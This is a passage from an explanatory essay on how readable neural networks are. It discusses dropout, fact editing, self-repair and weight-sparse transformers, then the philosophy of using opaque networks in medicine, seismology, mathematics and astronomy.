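Redundancy should also make it harder to change what a network has learned, because an edit to one copy of a fact may leave others untouched. Liu and colleagues tested this on the BERT language models they had trained with and without dropout. They took sets of facts of the same type, shuffled the answers, and tried to edit each model to give the new ones. For example, an edit might aim to make a model complete "The capital of France is" with "Rome". An edit succeeded only if it also worked for other wordings of the same fact.

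Liu and colleagues used two methods to edit the models. MEND trains a small extra network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a targeted change to the model's weights. ReFT leaves the weights alone and changes the activity at a few layers, along a small number of learned directions. With enough pretraining, MEND worked better on models trained without dropout. The difference was statistically significant over five random seeds (p < 0.0001), although they describe these models as only "slightly more editable". They found no significant difference with ReFT.

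Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact. They think the distance between these copies matters less for ReFT because it makes its changes in separate directions. They measured how well the edits worked but did not look for the copies. The models trained without dropout also predicted text better, which might itself have made them easier to edit.

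A network can also be easy to edit without being legible. MEND learns how to change the weights without anyone identifying where the fact is or which features represent it, so a modeller could use it successfully and still be unable to interpret the network.

### Self-repair without dropout

A network trained without dropout can still compensate for missing parts, and two studies of language models have examined this compensation in detail.

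McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout or any similar method. They gave it prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output for other prompts, which removed the information relevant to the original prompt. Finally, they measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the most likely answer.

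In one example, removing the contribution of layer 18 increased that of attention layer 20, which partly made up for the loss. Some later blocks of ordinary units, which normally lowered the score of the most likely answer, lowered it less after the removal. Removing a layer therefore often changed the score by less than the layer had directly contributed. A researcher who relied on removals alone would have underestimated how much these layers normally did.

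Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from language models of several families and sizes and found similar compensation. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes it was larger than the original loss.

Part of this compensation came from a standard step that rescales a model's activity just before the output. Suppose one head contributes 3 in one direction and the rest of the model contributes 4 in a perpendicular direction. The total has length 5, so dividing by this length reduces the rest of the model's contribution to 0.8. Without the head, the total has length 4, and the same contribution becomes 1. The rest of the model now has more influence, even though no other unit has changed its behaviour and the network contains no spare copy of the head.

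Models trained without dropout can also self-repair, so a removal that has little effect is not evidence that a model was trained with dropout. Dropout may still make a difference, but to measure it, researchers would need to train matched models with and without dropout and compare how well each compensates for the same removals.

### Why the measures disagree

The main comparisons of dropout differ in what they count as a readable network:

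| What the researchers measured | Study | Result with dropout | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of a unit's weights | Srivastava and colleagues | Clearer strokes in an autoencoder, coarser features in a Boltzmann machine | How units work together |
| Match between a unit and a named concept | Zhou and colleagues | More object detectors and fewer texture detectors | Concepts missing from the list, and a unit's other meanings |
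| Variation across a whole layer | Marshall and Kirchner | Fewer important directions and smoother responses | What any particular direction represents |
| Number of effective features | Bereska and colleagues | Up to 50% fewer | Whether each feature has its own unit |
| Success in changing facts | Liu and colleagues | Less success with MEND, no significant difference with ReFT | Where and how the model stores a fact |

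Suppose the digit classifier used the mixed code for two features, closed loops and slanted strokes. A researcher labelling units one at a time would find two clear detectors and two puzzling ones. The Network Dissection score might not reflect the puzzling units, because it uses only the best label for each unit. A probe trained on the whole layer could easily recover both features, even with two units missing. The feature count would be 2, the same as for a layer with one unit per feature and no redundancy. Removing any single unit might leave the classifier's answer unchanged.

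All of these results would correctly describe the same layer. A modeller would find it easy to tell from the layer whether the network represents loops, but harder to tell what the third unit does.

The studies also used very different networks, from parity networks with 16 hidden units to language models, and applied dropout in different places. None of them applied all five measures to one matched pair of networks, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the networks. The evidence that dropout increases redundancy is fairly consistent. It does not establish that networks trained with dropout are harder to interpret overall, and some of it suggests that their individual units are easier to interpret.

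### Training a network to be readable

A modeller can also constrain training specifically to make a network easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models by keeping only the largest weights after each update and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

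Limiting each unit to connections with only a few others discourages the network from spreading a feature over many units, whereas dropout encourages it. This limit is not strictly regularisation, because its purpose is to make the network legible rather than to improve its performance on new data.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the choice was whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the correct token. They held every unit outside the circuit at its average activity.

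The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the model did depend on the circuit.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

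Gao and colleagues also worked out how a model decided whether to close one list or two nested lists. The model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then checked whether the average was high enough. This explanation implies that a long list should cause mistakes, because the additional tokens lower the average. The complete model did fail on long lists, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Predicting an error on a new kind of input is stronger evidence of understanding than finding a plausible label for a unit.

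The researchers interpreted circuits for only three of the tasks, chosen because their circuits looked simple, and each took about a day's work. For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers have begun to train sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with components that translate activity between the two, hoping to use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one.

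*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a person can explain what a single weight does. This is usually impossible in an ordinary language model because the same weight takes part in many computations. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had such an explanation, far more than in the ordinary models used for comparison.

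## Cases from science and medicine

Few of the networks that scientists and doctors use are as readable as the weight-sparse models. Researchers still use them to predict diseases, find asteroids and work out the shapes of proteins. A network can predict well without explaining its predictions, so these uses leave open whether a person can learn why something happens from a network whose features nobody knows.

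Sullivan argues that opaque networks can help scientists understand phenomena, and that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. The argument relies on a distinction between two sorts of explanation. A how-possibly explanation describes something that could produce a phenomenon, as Schelling's model did for segregation. A how-actually explanation describes what does produce it. Sullivan holds that an opaque network can provide how-possibly explanations by itself, and can help with how-actually ones once researchers have enough evidence for the link. Sullivan supports this mainly by comparing three networks judged to be equally opaque.

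### Predicting diseases from medical records

In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) trained a network on the records of about 700,000 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They turned each patient's history into a list of 41,072 numbers covering diagnoses, medicines, procedures, tests and doctors' notes. Three autoencoders in sequence compressed this list into 500 numbers. During training, the software set randomly chosen inputs to zero, and the autoencoders learned to restore them. Ordinary classifiers made of decision trees then used the 500 numbers to predict, for 76,214 other patients, which of 78 diseases each would develop within a year.

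| Data given to the classifiers | AUC | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 0.659 | 0.805 | 0.084 |
| Records compressed by a simpler method (principal component analysis) | 0.696 | 0.879 | 0.104 |
| Records compressed by Deep Patient | 0.773 | 0.929 | 0.181 |

The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the disease than to a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

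Sullivan reports that Deep Patient increased accuracy by 15%, which is correct relative to using the raw records. The review *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* says that Deep Patient predicted disease with over 90% accuracy. Both figures are flattering because accuracy includes correct predictions that a patient will stay free of a disease. If 2% of patients develop it, a program that always predicts "no" is 98% accurate. The F-score leaves out these easy predictions and combines the share of real cases that a classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are right. For a single disease, an F-score of 0.18 could mean that the classifier finds half the cases and that 89% of its warnings are false.

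Deep Patient was still clearly better than the alternatives. For schizophrenia its AUC was 0.853, compared with 0.791 for the raw records. Among patients who received a new diagnosis within 30 days, its top prediction was right 39% of the time, compared with 32%. But no method reached an AUC of 0.6 for diabetes without complications. Miotto and colleagues think this is partly because the records they used showed how often a patient had a laboratory test but not the result. Doctors order diabetes tests at routine check-ups, so the number of tests is a poor indicator of who is ill.

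Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, rather than the development of disease. Its predictions show that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, but they do not explain why anyone develops it. Sullivan attributes this gap to link uncertainty. Discovering the problem with diabetes did not require reading the weights, because the modellers had chosen the inputs and knew that the network had no direct access to test results.

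### Moles and faces

The network that classifies photographs of moles has the least link uncertainty of the three. Its developers reported in 2017 that it was better than dermatologists at recognising melanoma, a skin cancer. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, and they use appearance to decide when to take a biopsy, so they have good reason to investigate any new visual pattern that the network links to melanoma. Sullivan concludes that the network can improve understanding even though nobody knows the details of how it works. This conclusion applies only to people like those in the training photographs, who were mostly white, because the network is unreliable on other skin tones.

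The network with the most link uncertainty came from a disputed 2018 study by Wang and Kosinski, who trained it to infer sexual orientation from dating-site photographs of white Americans. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified which was which 91% of the time. For women, the figure was 83%. These figures are AUCs, so they do not mean the network would correctly label 91% of the men in an ordinary crowd.

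Wang and Kosinski took the result as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth influences sexual orientation, which predicts that gay people will have facial features less typical of their gender. Sullivan rejects this inference. Other evidence counts against the theory, and the study treated orientation as fixed and binary and assumed that openly gay users of dating sites represent all gay people. Hormone exposure before birth also does not explain many of the features the network tracked, which the researchers had noted were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of dating photographs.

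This example does not fully fit Sullivan's conclusion, because the point about grooming is a claim about the network's features. Without that claim, one could still object that nobody had shown a connection with hormones, but knowing something about the features provided a specific alternative explanation.

### Objections to the comparison

Sullivan judges the three networks to be equally opaque, but nobody measured their opacity. Deep Patient works on medical codes, while the other two work on pictures, where a person can cover part of an image and see whether the answer changes. The studies also differ in subject, data and prior research, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of all these differences.

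Even if the networks were equally opaque, the comparison would show only that link uncertainty matters. It could not show that opacity doesn't matter, just as growing three plants at the same temperature cannot show that temperature has no effect. Philosophers who reject Sullivan's conclusion have made this point and several others.

Someone who does not know how a program computes factorials can still state in one line exactly what it should compute, but nobody can state such a rule for which images a neural network should classify as an 8. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of the size the digit classifier uses, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them.

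Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. Sullivan considers them good enough to show in general terms how a network works. Critics reply that each map describes the network's response to one image, and that some widely used methods produce similar maps even after the network's weights are scrambled.

Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, describes a network that made correct predictions for the wrong reasons. It accurately predicted the risk of death for patients with pneumonia, but it rated those who also had asthma as low risk. Their risk was low because of the treatment hospitals already gave them. A doctor who relied on the rating to plan treatment might withhold the care that was keeping these patients alive.

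A better theory of why networks do well on new data probably would not have helped here, though the critics hope it would help to exclude such errors. The low death rate among asthma patients was real, so a network that relied on it would also do well on new patients from the same hospitals. The missing information was how the hospitals treated asthma, which concerns the link.

The researchers also needed to know that the network gave asthma patients low ratings. They could learn this without reading any weights, by comparing its ratings for records that differ only in whether the patient has asthma. But someone would have to think of testing asthma, and a Deep Patient record has 41,072 items. Methods that reveal which features a network uses could suggest which items to test, and so reduce link uncertainty. The critics therefore deny that one can neatly separate understanding a network from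 establishing its link to the world. They accept that an opaque network can provide useful correlations and ideas for research, but not that it can provide anything close to a how-actually explanation.

Sullivan's later paper partly supports this position. Sullivan writes that how much someone must know about the learned weights depends partly on the risks in the particular case, and that the importance of different features can matter when deciding how to reduce link uncertainty. Opacity may therefore be no barrier in principle, even though in practice researchers often still have to find out some of what the network responds to.

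In the same paper, Sullivan responds to the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, who think that a network can help people understand only the relationships between features represented in its data. They consider it inappropriate to expect the network to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan answers that scientists study relationships in data to learn about something else. In the pneumonia data, patients with asthma survived more often, and a medical researcher wants to know whether asthma or the treatment protects people. Both sides agree that the network alone cannot answer this, but they disagree about whether the eventual answer counts as understanding gained from the network.

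A further objection is that a network is less like Schelling's model than Sullivan suggests. Schelling's model contains a mechanism, and researchers can check whether real people behave as it assumes. Deep Patient connects records with later diagnoses but does not specify a process that might lead from one to the other. On this view, networks resemble phenomenological models, which describe observed regularities without identifying their causes. Such models may be well supported by evidence and still leave the mechanism unknown. This seems right about Deep Patient, since its success shows how one could predict schizophrenia but not how schizophrenia could arise.

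### Patients' race in X-rays

A network's answers can correlate strongly with facts about the world even when nobody can identify the features responsible. In a well-known example, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports on networks that predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Self-reported race is a social category, and radiologists cannot recognise it from the same images. The study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), describes how the researchers tried to find out which features the networks used.

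| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-rays | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Body mass index, without an image | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age, without an image | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses, without an image | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Chest X-rays with one of nine squares blanked out | 0.90 to 0.91 |
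| Only one of the nine squares | 0.60 to 0.88 |

(The figures for X-rays are for identifying Black patients, except in the last two rows, where the task was to tell White patients from all others.)

The researchers also filtered out the larger structures in the images until they could no longer tell that these were X-rays, and the networks still performed well. The researchers could not trace this performance to any part of the image, level of detail or known difference between groups of patients. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that combinations of small differences may explain it.

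The tests at other hospitals matter because networks often learn accidental features of their data. According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, some networks meant to detect COVID-19 or pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Testing a network elsewhere can expose this error without anyone examining its weights. The race networks passed these tests, so they had learned something more general, but the tests did not show what it was. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* says that the explanation is unknown and may involve differences in general health.

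Later studies of other kinds of image had mixed results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. They were less accurate for race and performed less well at other institutions. The researchers concluded that the networks relied on known differences between patient groups. By contrast, a network in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction* predicted race from mammograms with an AUC of 0.951.

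Looking at what the networks responded to was more helpful with magnetic resonance scans of the heart. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, interpretability methods suggested that networks were classifying race mainly from areas outside the heart. The researchers confirmed this partial answer about the features by cropping the images tightly around the heart, which reduced accuracy almost to chance. When networks that outline the heart were trained on cropped images, the racial difference in their performance shrank but did not disappear.

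Doctors need to know whether networks that diagnose disease use a patient's race. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, kept its weights fixed and trained a new output layer to predict race from its hidden activity. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. A probe like this can show that the hidden activity contains information about race, but not that the network uses it for diagnosis. The preprint warns that such networks are likely to use race in their decisions, which this test does not establish. A hospital can check for harm more directly by comparing a network's error rates for different groups of patients, without knowing its features. Any difference is harder to correct if nobody can find the feature that causes it.

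### Forecasting aftershocks

A large network may also have learned something much simpler than its size suggests. In 2018 DeVries and colleagues trained a network to forecast where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. It had 12 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. Its inputs were the sizes of six components of the change in stress, together with the same six numbers with minus signs. The number of parameters was:

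(12 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 + 1) = 13,451

The network had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure based on the physics of stress. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, obtained the same AUC with a single unit that had one input, one weight and one bias. The input could be any of several simple measures of stress, including the sum of the absolute values of its components. At a threshold of 0.5, both models had a precision (the share of marked map cells that had an aftershock) of only 5.4%.

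Mignan and Broccardo then replaced stress, which seismologists have to estimate, with two quantities that are easier to measure. If r is the distance from the earthquake's rupture and d is the average distance the two sides of the fault moved, both in metres, their formula is:

score = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

For a movement of 1 metre, a cell 10 kilometres away scores 0.71 and a cell 100 kilometres away scores 0.20. Doubling the distance lowers the score as much as dividing the movement by four. The scores are not realistic probabilities, because the training data had a much larger share of cells with aftershocks than real maps do. This model had three parameters and an AUC of 0.86.

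This formula is easy to read, but it does not explain why aftershocks happen where they do. Distance might matter because of lasting changes in stress, because of shaking, or for some other reason. This supports Sullivan's view that knowing how a model works is not enough to understand the phenomenon it models.

The case also shows how comparing a network with simpler models can help explain it. Equal AUCs alone do not prove that two models make the same forecasts, since they could make different mistakes equally often. But DeVries and colleagues had also found that a few measures of stress accounted for nearly all the variation in their network's forecasts. Together these results give a good idea of what the network had learned, although nobody identified what any hidden unit represents.

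A neural network's advantage can depend on which simpler model it is compared with. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) reports that a network's advantage over a linear model disappeared once the researchers gave the linear model a separate base rate for each map cell. Someone who had seen only the comparison with the weaker linear model might have searched the network for a discovery that was not there.

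### Suggesting a hypothesis and justifying it

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity is a problem mainly when scientists present a network's output as a finding. If they use the output only to decide what to investigate, they can justify the eventual finding by other means. Philosophers of science have long made a similar distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they test them.

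The clearest of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and a number called its signature, which comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This was good evidence that a connection existed. They then calculated how sensitive the network's loss was to each measurement and found that three mattered most. From these three they defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. A search for counterexamples showed that their guess was wrong. After revising it, they proved that there is a constant c such that, for every knot K of a certain large class:

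|2 × signature(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³

Here vol and inj are two other geometric measurements of the knot. The proof does not refer to the network, and its soundness does not depend on where the idea came from. The mathematicians needed to know which inputs mattered, which they could have found out by trying different combinations, but they did not need to know the features in the hidden layers.

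Duede also cites the aftershock network, saying that it drew attention to measures of stress that geophysicists had not considered relevant. However, Mignan and Broccardo point out that some of the network's developers had already tested these measures in 2017 and found AUCs of about 0.85. The network may have increased interest in the measures, but it was not the source of the idea. The distinction between suggesting and justifying does not depend on this example.

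Medicine could use neural networks as a source of hypotheses in many ways. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions networks that can predict age, sex, smoking and blood pressure from photographs of the retina. Such a result can lead researchers to look for physical changes in the eye and test for them directly. Diagnosis is different because the patient receives the network's output itself, and there may be no later test to check it.

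### Checking results from outside

Some networks' outputs can be checked against observations. AlphaFold2, a network developed by Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Duede gives protein folding as an example of a finding that opacity makes hard to justify, since nobody can evaluate the network's reasons for a prediction. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists normally rely on trusted colleagues to understand what they themselves do not, and that with an opaque network there may be no such colleague. *Of opaque oracles* disagrees with Duede and replies to Koskinen that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2 if trustworthy researchers have tested its reliability well, even if none of them understands what it learned.

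This is persuasive for protein structures, because experimenters can measure a structure and compare it with the prediction. Duede accepts that a record of success provides some support, but thinks it usually falls short of what a scientific discipline demands. The record helps more when a new protein closely resembles those in the tests. Even a perfect record would justify only the predicted structure, and would not explain how the protein folds into it.

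AlphaFold2 shows that scientists can sometimes justifiably rely on an opaque network, but one case cannot establish how often. Counting the successes and failures that philosophers discuss would not show this either, because philosophers choose their examples for being striking.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, try to state when relying on an opaque network is justified. They begin with a search for asteroids in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. More than 11,000 volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, which became training data for a network. The network found 2,487 possible new trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. The scientists did not need to know how the network recognised a trail, because they could look at the pictures themselves. To estimate how many trails it missed, they would also have to examine a sample of the pictures it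 rejected.

An image of a black hole is harder to check. The Event Horizon Telescope combines signals from radio telescopes around the world, but they capture so little of the incoming information that many different images fit the data. Software fills the gaps using assumptions about what a plausible image looks like. The project collects data faster than its scientists can analyse them, and they published images from the 2018 observations only in 2024. Neural networks could speed up the analysis.

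Doboszewski and Elder propose that scientists can trust an opaque method under three conditions. Its training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, researchers must keep track of biases their choices introduce, and they must test the method in a domain that other methods have already explored. Beyond that domain, its results must also agree with those of independent methods. By these standards, a network could help monitor a black hole at a resolution that astronomers have already achieved. The conditions are cautious, and a network that meets them will often save time rather than reveal something no other method could.

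The imaging method PRIMO shows why independent evidence matters. Its developers used 30,720 simulated images to produce a picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87 about twice as sharp as the original. The extra detail comes from patterns in the simulations, and some of it is finer than the telescopes can resolve. Nothing else can currently confirm that detail, so Doboszewski and Elder do not consider it reliable. Agreement between the PRIMO picture and the earlier one is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulations used an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the same observations. PRIMO is not a deep neural network, and these doubts do not concern the opacity of learned weights.

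Testing a model on data from another source can show that it is wrong without showing why. Doboszewski and Elder describe a machine learning model that used the properties of a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10%. It worked on galaxies from the collection of simulations it was trained on but failed on galaxies from another. Because nobody knew what the model had learned, the researchers could not easily tell which difference between the collections caused the failure.

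Astronomers have the same difficulty with simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, even though people wrote the equations and code. They compared the simulations with 11 facts drawn from observations, and no simulation matched them all. Six appeared to at first, but when the astronomers ran those simulations for longer, each failed to match at least one fact. The astronomers cannot yet tell whether the physics is incomplete, one of the measurements is wrong, or the calculations are too coarse.
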